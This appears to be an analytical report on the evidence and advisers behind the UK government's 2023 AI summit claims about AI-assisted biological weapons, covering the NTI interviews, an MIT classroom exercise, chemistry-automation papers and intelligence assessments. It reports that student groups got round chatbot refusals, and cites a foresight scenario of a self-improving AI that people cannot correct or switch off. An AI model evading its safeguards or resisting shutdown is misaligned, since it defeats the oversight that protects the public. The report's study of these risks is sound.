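Nobody on the list had a post in biosecurity. The closest were a senior lecturer in the bioengineering department at Imperial College and a few people who worked on AI in medicine. The Government Office for Science also thanked unnamed officials from many departments and agencies, including the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Department of Health and Social Care. Some of them may well have specialised in biological threats.

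Eight experts reviewed the discussion paper: Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Alexander Babuta, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. They specialised in AI, AI policy or the safety of computer systems, and none was known for work on biosecurity. The UK government wrote that the paper did not represent their views and that they had "only provided comments for consideration". Their role as reviewers is therefore not evidence that they endorsed the paper's claims about biology, or even commented on them.

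Four people appear on more than one of the government's lists. McDermid contributed to both papers, Bengio and Christiano sat on the Taskforce's board and reviewed the discussion paper, and van Someren sat on the board and was among the Government Office for Science's contributors. The two papers and the board account for 61 different people, none of them a biosecurity specialist, judging by their posts and main fields.

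Job titles are only a rough guide to what people know, and these papers covered much more than biology. Still, the count is evidence against the idea that officials asked biosecurity experts which AI risks mattered most and then followed their advice. If specialists did shape the emphasis on biological risk, they did so through government departments, contractors or private conversations. The count also means that few of the people who commented on the papers would have had the expertise to notice a weak claim about laboratory work.

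### The outside research groups

Several organisations outside government had views on AI and biology and could pass them on. The table lists what they did in public separately from their formal links with the government.

| Organisation | Relevant public work in 2023 | Formal link with the summit papers or Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks | A report in October on AI and the development of biological weapons | None in the published lists |
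| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group | Joint authorship of a July paper on regulating frontier AI | One affiliate, an economist, contributed to the foresight paper |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | A researcher's welcome in March for the white paper's line on AI biosecurity | Two researchers contributed to the foresight paper |
| Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute | Research on AI and national security | One researcher contributed to the foresight paper; the director, Babuta, reviewed the discussion paper |
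| Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation | A proposal in June for a national AI laboratory | None in the published lists |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit | A report on AI and the life sciences, which officials cited in the discussion paper | None in the published lists |
| RAND | A comparison of language models with web search, unfinished at the time of the summit | Taskforce partner from September |

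CLTR had the most relevant staff of the British groups, including a head of biosecurity policy, and the best opportunity to connect biology with AI. But its clearest statement of what it wanted came after the summit, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. In that paper, Smith, Rose and colleagues argued that work on frontier models had begun but that specialised biological tools needed a different approach. They did not think direct testing of these tools was practical yet, and recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, research on technical safeguards and voluntary guidelines for developers.

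Those recommendations suggest that CLTR did not get everything it wanted from the summit. The government had included narrow biological AI in the summit's scope, but its practical work concentrated on general-purpose models. If CLTR had controlled the biological agenda, it would have had less reason to ask for these basic steps afterwards. It may still have helped persuade officials that the subject mattered.

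GovAI more plausibly affected the summit's vocabulary. The law firm Bristows traced much of the summit's focus to the July paper that GovAI researchers helped write. One of the paper's examples of a dangerous capability was letting someone without expertise design and make new biological or chemical weapons. The paper therefore linked frontier AI, misuse and biology more than two months before officials did in the summit's introduction.

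The paper is the closest any outside group came to demonstrated influence, but that influence was on the definition of frontier AI, not on biology, which officials had already raised in March. In its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI mentions that the paper was cited in expert testimony to the US Congress and in an international scientific report on AI safety, and says that major governments were paying considerable attention to regulating frontier AI. It does not take credit for the summit's choice of risks.

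There is clearer evidence that CSER and the Turing's security centre were consulted than that CLTR was, but the papers they were consulted on covered AI risk in general, and their researchers may or may not have raised biology. The case that the Tony Blair Institute pressed the biological risk is weaker still. In June it proposed a laboratory to study advanced AI broadly, and the access that Dunn describes is Blair's contact a year later with Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, about how AI could make the state more productive.

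RAND had the strongest formal role of any group in the table because it was working with the Taskforce before the summit. It was trying to measure the risk, while most of the others were warning about it. A finding that language models added nothing to web search would have been as relevant to the government as a finding that they added something.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find ways to do the most good with their money and careers. Some prioritise preventing global catastrophes, especially from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. In autumn 2023 several publications argued that people and funders linked to the movement had captured Sunak's AI policy and turned it towards remote dangers. Politico published a widely read version of the charge. The Citizens (2023), a journalistic non-profit, published another and repeated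 much of it in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) two days before the summit.

The Citizens focused on a few members of the Taskforce. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping to plan its work, had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from funders linked to the movement. The largest was $1 million from Open Philanthropy, which also supported Sandbrink's doctorate. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money. But grants to academics usually pay for research and staff, and neither publication showed that he had taken the money as income.

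Christiano had closer ties to Open Philanthropy. He was a technical adviser to the foundation in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked. He also shared a home at the time with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on its page about the grant. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC. Christiano was on the Taskforce's advisory board when it made ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, one of its first partners.

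Other parts of the case had little to do with effective altruism. The Citizens objected that Google had given money to Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and that Hassabis and another founder of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company. These are possible conflicts of interest with a technology company, but they do not show that the people involved shared a philosophy. Such links can be found almost anywhere in AI research, so counting them all as evidence of the movement's influence would overstate it.

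The department did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and how its rules on conflicts worked in practice, or to its request for general comment. The article contains no reply from Christiano or Krueger. The Frontier AI Taskforce had said in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. In October the government added that Hogarth and the department were responsible for identifying any conflicts Hogarth had. These statements described a procedure but did not disclose what interests anyone had declared.

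Ministers defended the agenda without discussing the movement. Donelan said on a podcast that the summit had to focus on frontier AI because nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, replied that many well-funded organisations, often connected to technology companies, were already working on catastrophic AI risk. Both could be right, since Donelan was talking about international discussions and AlgorithmWatch about research groups. Clifford told MPs that he rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks, and that the summit had also covered bias, misinformation and interference in elections.

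The critics were mostly attacking the attention given to existential risk, and The Citizens offered no evidence about biology. They could have made a better argument about biology by pointing to Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both AI safety and biosecurity, and its grants had gone to GovAI, NTI and RAND as well as to Sandbrink. It had helped to create a group of people who thought about the risks from AI and biology together. When officials put the two in the same sentence in March 2023, the pairing would have been familiar to anyone in that group but odd to most other people in AI policy.

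This makes it plausible that the movement had some effect on how officials saw the subject. It does not show how the idea reached the white paper, which could have happened by other routes, including the government's existing work on biological security. Security officials could have concluded on their own that a technology which spreads expert knowledge might help terrorists. The source of funding also does not determine whether a claim is true. RAND's comparison with web search could have undermined the warnings about biological risk, whoever paid for it.

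The charge that advisers steered the agenda towards their own interests fits loss of control better than biology. Christiano and Krueger both specialised in keeping AI systems under control. The Taskforce announced their roles on 7 September, three days after ministers had used biosecurity as their only example, and loss of control entered the public description of the summit about two weeks later. That may be a coincidence, since the white paper had already mentioned artificial general intelligence.

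Hogarth's second report distinguished the Taskforce from the summit team, which also casts doubt on The Citizens' view that the Taskforce set the agenda, though both sat in the same department and Clifford worked with both. The Taskforce's partners and recruits were also more varied than the critics suggested. They included Rumman Chowdhury, who studied the social harms of AI, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on giving the public a say in the technology. One of the four demonstrations the Taskforce prepared for the summit covered societal harm, and the others covered misuse, loss of control and unpredictable progress.

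Drafts of the September introduction with officials' comments, and notes of the meetings with executives, would be much better evidence than grants and friendships. Without them, nobody can say which adviser, if any, persuaded officials to make biological attack a leading example.

The argument over Clifford's position resumed in September 2026, when he took a senior job at Anthropic. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling objected that the company had hired a man with access to every senior politician who mattered, and noted that Sunak worked for it too. Officials had agreed safeguards that would have let Clifford remain chair of ARIA, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026), but he resigned on 6 September and agreed to stay only until 6 November. The appointment is a fair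 reason to ask about the government's relationship with Anthropic, but it is poor evidence of whose advice he was passing on when he talked about biological weapons on television in 2023.

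## The government discussion paper and its evidence on biological uplift

*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper of 25 October 2023, has a passage of about 390 words, headed "Dual Use Science risks", on the evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons. The PDF edition is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". Officials wrote in the introduction that they had concentrated on evidence for risks, and that some experts thought some of these risks were overstated. The passage is therefore better read as a case for investigating the danger than as an estimate of its size.

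It has 16 footnotes. Six cite Carter, Wheeler and colleagues' *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), a report that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had not yet published. One cites the MIT classroom exercise, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Another cites a chemistry experiment from Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes's *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023). Three cite ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry software, which Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) present in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. The other five define terms or cite papers about particular biological design tools.

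The table lists the claims in the order officials made them. "Observed" means someone had already seen what the claim describes, "projected" means officials expected it later, and "disputed" means experts disagreed or nobody had the evidence to decide.

| Part of the passage | Claim | Status in October 2023 | Source that officials cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Experts disagree about the size of the risk | Disputed | Carter and colleagues |
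| Current capabilities | Models give tailored knowledge and laboratory instructions | Observed; usefulness to an attacker disputed | Carter and colleagues |
| | Systems may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials | Observed for biology, in one exercise | Soice and colleagues |
| | Models have some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments | Observed, according to experts | Carter and colleagues |
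| | Web search and specialised software improve these abilities | Observed in chemistry | Bran and colleagues |
| | Models can direct laboratory robots or cloud laboratories | Observed in chemistry, for a robot | Boiko and colleagues |
| | Design tools can produce simple new proteins | Observed | Carter and colleagues and two technical papers |
| | Design tools help engineer agents with several desired properties | Disputed for anything as complex as a pathogen | The same three |
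| | Design tools are often open source | Observed | Three technical papers |
| | Frontier AI can operate specialised tools and make them more accessible | Observed in chemistry; benefit to beginners untested | Bran and colleagues |
| | Frontier AI may gain similar abilities itself | Projected | Bran and colleagues |
| Projected capabilities | Models will know more, reason better and plan better | Projected | None |
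| | Laboratory instructions will become easier to follow and science more automated | Projected | Carter and colleagues |
| | Whether frontier AI adds anything to web search is unclear | Disputed | None |
| Potential impacts | Current systems have had limited impact | Observed, in officials' judgement | None |
| | Current systems pose risks where supply chains are already weak | Disputed | None |
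| | Significant barriers to novel laboratory work remain | Observed; their height disputed | Carter and colleagues |
| | Better AI and automation could lower some barriers | Projected | None |

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative report

NTI released its report in the week of the summit, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI could be used to develop bioweapons if not regulated urgently*. NTI's own announcement, *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards to Prevent Misuse*, mentioned the work that would follow "this week's discussions". Anyone who read the discussion paper on 25 October therefore had to wait several days to check more than a third of its biological footnotes. The UK government's web edition of the paper, updated in April 2025, still describes the report as "forthcoming".

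Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 people who worked on AI, biosecurity, laboratory biology, biotechnology or the governance of new technology. In August 2023 they discussed their preliminary findings with the interviewees and other experts at an online workshop. They wrote the recommendations themselves, without trying to reach a consensus or running any experiments.

Interviews can show what specialists believe and why they disagree, but they cannot show how much a chatbot helps a beginner. The discussion paper also attributes opinions to "some", "many" or "a few" experts without giving numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "some experts" means three people or fifteen.

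Still, the report gave officials biosecurity expertise that they lacked. None of the named people who worked on the government's two papers or sat on the Taskforce's board specialised in biosecurity. Several of the 27 participants listed by NTI did, including Sandbrink, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, and two executives of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that the Taskforce hired in October. The footnotes are the clearest sign that specialists' views reached the discussion paper.

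However, the sources are less independent than they look. Officials cited Sandbrink, the MIT exercise and the NTI report separately, but Sandbrink took part in NTI's consultation, as did Esvelt, who had conceived the MIT exercise. Carter and colleagues, who wrote the NTI report, also adapted its main diagram of the risk from Sandbrink's paper. The consultation also included two people from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and DeepMind staff commented on a draft.

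NTI's experts broadly agreed that AI would let more people engineer living things, and would therefore probably bring some risk. They disagreed about how much risk, and about which tools were most dangerous. Nearly all thought a malicious person could use a language model to get information about causing harm with a biological agent. They were split over how useful that information would be, partly because such a person could already search the internet.

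The government fairly summarised its source in saying that experts disagreed and that models have "some ability" to design and troubleshoot experiments. Many of the experts had mentioned that ability, and several thought a chatbot could quickly give a newcomer the understanding of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. But academics who had asked more technical questions found the answers imprecise. Officials had only these impressions from informed users, and no measurements.

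### The MIT classroom exercise

Officials wrote that "studies have shown" that AI systems may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials, but they cited one study, which was about pandemics, not chemical weapons.

Soice and colleagues held the exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group was asked to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The groups had one hour and one computer each, and could question GPT-4 (up to 25 times), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several openly available models.

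Within the hour, the chatbots had named agents that specialists already considered pandemic threats and had directed the students to published methods, commercial suppliers and contract laboratories. Two of the three groups met occasional refusals and got round them, while the third met none. The groups' reports became the basis of the paper, which Esvelt drafted with help from GPT-4, one of the models the students had questioned.

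The authors described the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise". They kept no detailed records and did not repeat prompts to see whether the answers changed. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they probably knew better than most beginners what to ask. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and there was no comparison group limited to web search, so nobody can separate what the chatbots contributed from what the students might have found online.

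Nobody did any laboratory work either, and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a procedure. In the invented titration example, this would be like putting written questions to the model without asking anyone to measure the vinegar. The exercise showed that chatbots would provide relevant information, but not whether a novice could use it. Researchers have since tested that in studies including *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

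Two of the paper's conclusions are hard to reconcile. According to the body of the paper, chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", mainly because of gaps in public knowledge, since none of the agents the chatbots had suggested was especially likely to start a pandemic. According to the abstract, however, language models will make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible once someone credibly identifies them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

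An hour of questions could not establish that. The authors relied on their own judgement that published instructions were already detailed enough and that an attacker could pay others to do the difficult parts. Anyone who thinks tacit knowledge is the main obstacle will reject the first claim, and the exercise tested neither.

Officials used the cautious phrase "may provide instruction" rather than repeat the stronger conclusion, and the exercise supports that phrase for biology. The trade publication Science|Business wrote that the experiment would "send shivers down the spine" of anyone who had lived through COVID-19, but it also noted that the chatbots' instructions were incomplete.

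### Language models that run chemistry experiments

Officials had better evidence that a language model could direct laboratory equipment. Boiko and colleagues, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system in which GPT-4 received a request in ordinary English and chose among searching the web, consulting the equipment's documentation, writing code to do calculations, and running an experiment.

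For the main test, the researchers gave the system a set of chemicals and a robot that moves small amounts of liquid, and asked it to carry out two standard reactions. It looked up the conditions, chose suitable chemicals from those available, calculated the quantities and wrote a program for the robot. The program contained the wrong name for a piece of equipment, so the system went back to the documentation and corrected it. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

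Officials made a slightly wider claim, that language models could direct "laboratory robots or cloud labs", the latter being automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. In the April 2023 paper they cited, the system picked the right commands from a cloud laboratory's documentation but did not run an experiment there. Only the later version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), published seven weeks after the summit, included such an experiment. It was a routine analysis of a caffeine sample, and an air bubble got into the equipment with the sample. For the main reactions, the researchers still moved the plates of chemicals by hand.

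ChemCrow works in a similar way. GPT-4 reasons about a task, selects a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. Officials cited a 2023 version of the paper. In the version published in May 2024, Bran and colleagues gave the model 18 tools and had it plan and make an insect repellent and three known catalysts on an IBM robotic platform. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it called for too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the platform accepted it.

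The researchers also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow because its chemistry was more accurate. A second copy of GPT-4, used as an examiner, rated plain GPT-4's answers higher because they were fluent and looked complete, although they contained errors. This is relevant to the risk from novices, who may be no better than the automated examiner at spotting confidently stated errors.

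Neither experiment measured uplift, because neither compared people using the system with people using only the underlying tools. Bran and colleagues wrote that someone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time. They also wrote that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts, but the people who assessed it were experts.

Both experiments were in chemistry. They bear directly on the government's claims about chemical weapons, which the passage also covered, but support its claims about biology only by analogy. One important weakness in the analogy is that, according to Carter and colleagues, researchers had fully automated some chemistry but could automate only parts of the work with living systems, and it was unclear when that would change.

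Officials cited ChemCrow in three footnotes, one of them for the prediction that frontier AI "may itself feature similar abilities" to specialised biological tools. ChemCrow is not evidence for that prediction. Bran and colleagues had connected GPT-4 to outside software because the model was unreliable at chemistry on its own. The prediction may still be right, and Sandbrink had made a version of it.

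### Biological design tools in a paper about frontier AI

Officials excluded narrow AI, including AlphaFold, from the discussion paper, but in the passage on dual-use science they named AlphaFold2 as an example of a biological design tool. They acknowledged the exception ("While our focus is on frontier AI") and justified it by noting that people can use frontier models and design tools together. The paragraph on these tools makes up nearly a quarter of the passage and has seven of its 16 footnotes.

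The exception is reasonable, because design tools are the AI systems that might make a biological attack more severe. AlphaFold2 was an odd example, though, because it does not itself produce designs.

Officials made three main claims about the tools. The first, that the tools could already produce new proteins with simple functions, is well supported. NTI's experts reported that 20% to 50% of designs worked in the most successful kinds of task, although scientists still had to test the designs in a laboratory and improve them.

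Good evidence also supports the claim that these tools are often open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply. Carter and colleagues listed 19 examples of biological design tools and classed 15 of them as open source, compared with two of the eight general language models on their list.

The third claim goes further than its sources. Officials wrote that design tools could already "support the engineering of biological agents with combinations of desired properties". In writing about biosecurity, "biological agents" usually means pathogens and toxins, and many readers would have thought of an enhanced pathogen. But Carter and colleagues described most tools for designing anything beyond individual proteins as immature, and reported great uncertainty about whether and when AI could reliably design something as complex as a pathogen. Officials may have meant something more modest, since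 the technical papers they cited were about engineering proteins, but their wording did not make that clear.

### Projected capabilities and remaining barriers

The UK government expected future models to know more, reason better and make more complex plans. It gave no source for this there, but had argued earlier in the paper that progress would probably continue for several years as developers used more computing power and data.

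The discussion paper also reported that some people expected laboratory instructions to become more accessible as models learned to "generate images and video". It cited the NTI report for this, but the experts in that report thought instead that future models might watch recordings of a person's laboratory work and tell them what was going wrong. That would be much closer to having a teacher, and might convey some of the tacit knowledge that written advice leaves out. A generated video would add less, because the internet already has plenty of demonstrations. The NTI report was unpublished when officials used it, so its text may have changed afterwards.

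The discussion paper's most important reservation, that studies had not yet controlled for web search, appears under projected capabilities, though it concerns the evidence about models that already existed. Someone who read only the part on current capabilities would learn that chatbots give tailored instructions and explain how to get materials, but not that a search engine might have been just as helpful.

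In the final part, officials wrote that AI systems had so far had a limited impact on biological and chemical security. They thought the main present danger was supply chains that were already vulnerable. This fits the MIT exercise, where some of the more worrying answers were about buying materials and services. But with or without a chatbot, an attacker can exploit suppliers that do not check their customers. Carter and colleagues reported that it was unclear how far a malicious person could get by hiring outside laboratories.

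The government then said that "significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work", again citing the NTI report. In that report, Carter and colleagues say that an attacker with little expertise would still need money, facilities, materials and practical laboratory skill, even to produce a well-studied pathogen. The government's statement is therefore narrower than the evidence it cites, unless officials used "novel" to mean new to the person doing the work.

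They added that better AI and laboratory automation could soon lower some of the barriers. NTI's experts thought this possible but expected some kinds of biological work to remain hard to automate. Few worried about malicious people misusing automated science, and some of those who did were thinking of government weapons programmes rather than the non-state actors the summit concentrated on.

The evidence supported the passage's cautious statements but did not fully support a few of the bolder ones. It was enough to justify more research, which was the paper's stated purpose. It could not show that a chatbot had given anyone uplift towards a biological weapon, and officials did not claim that one had.

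### Comparison with cyber-attack and loss of control

Biological risk had been the government's first public example of the dangers of frontier AI, but officials wrote much less about it than about cyber-attacks or loss of control.

| | Dual-use science | Cyber-attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 390 | 745 | 1,200 |
| Footnotes | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Most concrete evidence | Expert interviews, one classroom exercise and chemistry experiments | Reports of criminals already using AI | Experiments on persuasion, deception and AI agents |
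| Officials' view of current systems | Limited impact | Limited uplift, but already of use to criminals | Not capable enough to pose a significant risk |
| Officials' view of the future | Potential to increase dangerous capabilities | Likely to make existing risks significantly worse | "Hypothetical and hotly disputed" |

The government may have kept the biological passage short to avoid publishing anything useful to an attacker, although it did not say so. The shortage of evidence is a simpler explanation.

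The cyber evidence was stronger in one respect because people were already attacking computers with help from AI. Officials cited reports of criminals using it to impersonate trusted voices and write convincing fraudulent messages, and members of hacking forums who said ChatGPT had helped them rewrite malicious software. Many of these sources were news articles or posts by security companies, so they were not especially rigorous, but they described things that had happened. The biological passage contains no case of anyone using AI in an attempted attack.

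Officials were more confident about the risk of cyber-attacks than about biological misuse. They wrote that AI developments "will increase the scale and speed of attacks", but mostly used "may", "could" and "potential" in the biological passage. However, they said current models gave hackers only limited uplift because the answers were often false or unhelpful.

Officials also discussed defence at some length in the cyber section, including how AI could detect intrusions and find weaknesses before attackers did. The biological passage has no such discussion and, apart from a reference to "tremendous beneficial applications", describes only the risks. Officials could have drawn on the NTI report, whose experts expected AI to help detect outbreaks, trace engineered organisms to their makers and speed up vaccine design. One expert thought AI tools could allow new antibodies to be designed from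 a pathogen's genome within days and produced within weeks.

"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" devoted three times as much text to loss of control as to biology, but was more doubtful about it and reported that some experts thought the subject distracted from present harms. Its evidence on loss of control included an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model and afterwards tended to agree with the model. The paper could cite no similar study of how AI affects people's ability to do biology.

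Critics of the warnings about loss of control doubted that it would ever happen. Few of NTI's experts doubted that AI could give some help to a person with bad intentions, but they disagreed about whether that help would make a practical difference.

### Objections from biosecurity specialists

Several of NTI's experts objected that a chatbot might save an attacker some time but would add very little to what a patient person could already find online. The main reply, which Sandbrink had made in June, was that a chatbot also combines and explains what it finds.

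A related objection was that chatbots make things up. A novice who follows a false instruction may waste months and often cannot tell which instruction was false. Carter and colleagues reported that some but not all AI experts expected developers to greatly reduce the problem within five years. Even without better models, someone with training in a neighbouring field might recognise many of the errors, and might already have laboratory skills and access to equipment. Carter and colleagues thought such people could find the information without AI but might find it faster with it. If so, people with partial training are the main concern, and the MIT exercise tested the wrong group because it excluded participants with graduate training in science.

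Some specialists thought the focus on chatbots was a mistake. Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues warned in *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?* (March 2023) that new software for designing proteins was getting far less notice than chatbots and might create significant opportunities for misuse. Ekins and Lentzos had both worked on the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules. The discussion paper partly met this objection with its paragraph on design tools. But some of NTI's experts were sceptical about the risk from these tools, pointing out that using them took expertise and that a design on a computer is a long way from a working organism.

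Experts in biological weapons raised a more basic difficulty, which applies to both language models and design tools. Much of the work of making an effective weapon is predicting how it will behave after release, and they thought AI was far from being able to do that. Carter and colleagues gave COVID-19 as an example. Scientists had the virus's genome early in the pandemic but could not work out from it how easily the disease would spread or how severe it would be. The course of the pandemic also depended on public health measures and how people behaved.

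Soice and colleagues accepted part of this, since they too thought no publicly known agent was both accessible and likely to cause a pandemic. But they replied that scientists were "virtually certain" to find one eventually and would probably publish it, and that by then chatbots would be available to explain it to anyone. This argument is as much about future discoveries in biology as about AI, and none of the evidence that officials cited in October 2023 could be used to test it.

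## The intelligence assessment, the foresight paper and the Prime Minister's speech

The British government released two annexes with its discussion paper, and Rishi Sunak presented all three documents in a speech on 26 October 2023. Annex A was the Government Office for Science's foresight paper on AI up to 2030. Annex B was a security assessment of generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content) up to 2025. The security assessment lists weapons last among its risks, and the foresight paper has one sentence about biological weapons, but Sunak mentioned chemical and biological weapons before any other danger.

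### The security assessment

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* is based on research, expert opinion, public sources and intelligence assessments. It covers about the next 18 months from when it was written and leaves out military uses of AI.

The intelligence assessment sorted the risks into three overlapping groups. Digital risks, such as cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, were the most likely and would have the highest impact up to 2025. Political and social risks, such as mass deception, would become equally significant as more people used the technology. Physical risks would probably rise as generative AI became part of infrastructure and other physical systems. Biological weapons do not fit well into any of these groups, because officials described the physical risks mainly as failures of AI-run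 systems and attacks on them.

Officials then described six of "the most significant risks that could manifest by 2025". The first five were cyber-attacks, new weaknesses in digital systems, loss of trust in information, political influence, and insecure or inappropriate use of AI by organisations. The sixth was "weapon instruction", the use of generative AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including those with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The word "biological" appears nowhere else in the assessment.

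Officials did not say the list was in order of importance, so weapon instruction's place at the end is only weak evidence that they thought it the least important of the six. Its inclusion means they considered it one of the most significant risks. The current web edition repeats the entry on cyber-attacks after weapon instruction, apparently by mistake. The UK government's original PDF has only the six.

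According to the entry on weapon instruction, AI companies were building safeguards, but some worked better than others. An attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, though officials thought these barriers had been falling and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend".

In a separate paragraph on terrorists, officials listed six activities that AI might help with: propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning. They added that dependence on physical supply chains "will almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. In the discussion paper, by contrast, officials had treated vulnerable supply chains as the main present danger. The two papers give quite different impressions of how much protection supply chains offer, but both can be true, since an attacker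 has to get materials from somewhere and some suppliers do not check their customers.

### What "almost certainly" meant

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the Probability Yardstick, to give words such as "likely" a numerical meaning. The UK government included it at the end of the security assessment.

| Phrase | Probability | Example from the security assessment |
|---|---|---|
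| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as biotechnology or quantum computing |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical risks will rise as generative AI enters more physical systems |
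| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Physical supply chains will remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks |

Officials were therefore at least 95% confident that supply chains would still hinder an attacker. They did not say by how much. An attacker could be hindered and still succeed, so the 95% is not the probability that an attack would fail.

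The assessment contains no probability for a biological attack, with or without AI. In the entry on weapon instruction, officials wrote that generative AI "can" assemble knowledge and "could" speed up the fall in barriers, but neither word is on the probability scale. They did judge it "likely", or 55% to 75%, that any extra risk from AI's effect on fields such as biotechnology would come mostly after 2025.

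The intelligence assessment also used "almost certainly" for a more worrying forecast, that generative AI would enable less sophisticated attackers to do things they previously could not. This is compatible with the forecast about supply chains, which is only about sophisticated physical attacks, because the more worrying forecast covers attacks of every kind, including online fraud and hacking.

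### The foresight paper

*Future Risks of Frontier AI* mentions biological weapons once, in the first of its five scenarios for 2030. In this scenario, open-source developers combine AI systems into highly capable agents in the late 2020s and release them without much protection against misuse. Cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and more severe. In 2030, the intelligence agencies begin to learn of terrorists who are "trying to develop bioweapons using these tools". The scenario ends without anyone having made a bioweapon.

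The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that "scenarios are not predictions", so one scenario in five should not be read as a 20% chance. It deliberately left out largely benign futures so that policymakers could test their plans against difficult ones. Biological weapons do not appear in the other four scenarios, which are about job losses, widespread fraud and other misuse, a system that its developer calls artificial general intelligence, and AI that disappoints its investors.

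The paper's section on existential risk, which it defines as human extinction or the collapse of society, describes three ways that AI might lead to catastrophe:

- A highly independent, self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and they cannot correct it or switch it off.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model controls or underlies many essential systems, which then fail.
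- People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend permanently on technology they do not fully understand.

None of these includes an engineered pandemic, although it is one of the more obvious ways that a small group might try to kill a very large number of people. The omission may reflect a view that even a terrible pandemic would fall short of the paper's definition. The paper is also inconsistent about misuse. According to its summary, an existential threat from future AI could not be ruled out if the AI was "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", but the equivalent sentence in the main text leaves out "misused".

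The rest of *Future Risks of Frontier AI* adds little about biology. Its list of future risks includes "reducing barriers to access harmful information", and the first of its eight categories of risk is "providing new capabilities to a malicious actor". Either could cover a biological attack, but the paper does not say so. None of its 189 references has a title about biosecurity or biological weapons. The only other biological hazard in the paper is a death cap mushroom, in a picture that shows how well a model can identify images. The named contributors included no biosecurity specialist, which may explain the limited coverage.

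The foresight paper also reproduces the intelligence analysts' scale at the end. Its summary says that many experts saw an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely", which on that scale means 10% to 20%. That would be an alarming estimate of the chance of extinction or social collapse. The main text says that many experts gave it "very low likelihood". Both phrases probably summarise what experts had said in ordinary English and were not meant to imply the figures on the scale.

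Biology remained a minor subject in the fuller version of the foresight paper, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024). The office consulted more than 70 experts and completed the report in January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. The key findings repeat the earlier paper's main risks, such as disinformation, cyber-attacks and harmful information, without naming biology.

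That changed in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with the AI Security Institute and the science department. Its key findings list "AI's dual-use scientific capabilities" among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in AI, after cyber-attacks and before systems operating outside human control.

### Sunak's speech

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He began with the benefits of AI, describing a visit that morning to Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were building a model to diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks, strokes and Parkinson's disease from a picture of the eye. He then said the responsible thing was to be honest about the dangers too.

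In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, "including an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". This made the security assessment sound more like the work of intelligence agencies than its own description does, since officials had listed intelligence as only one of their sources. Sunak said the reports "provide a stark warning", and the first danger he named was that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons".

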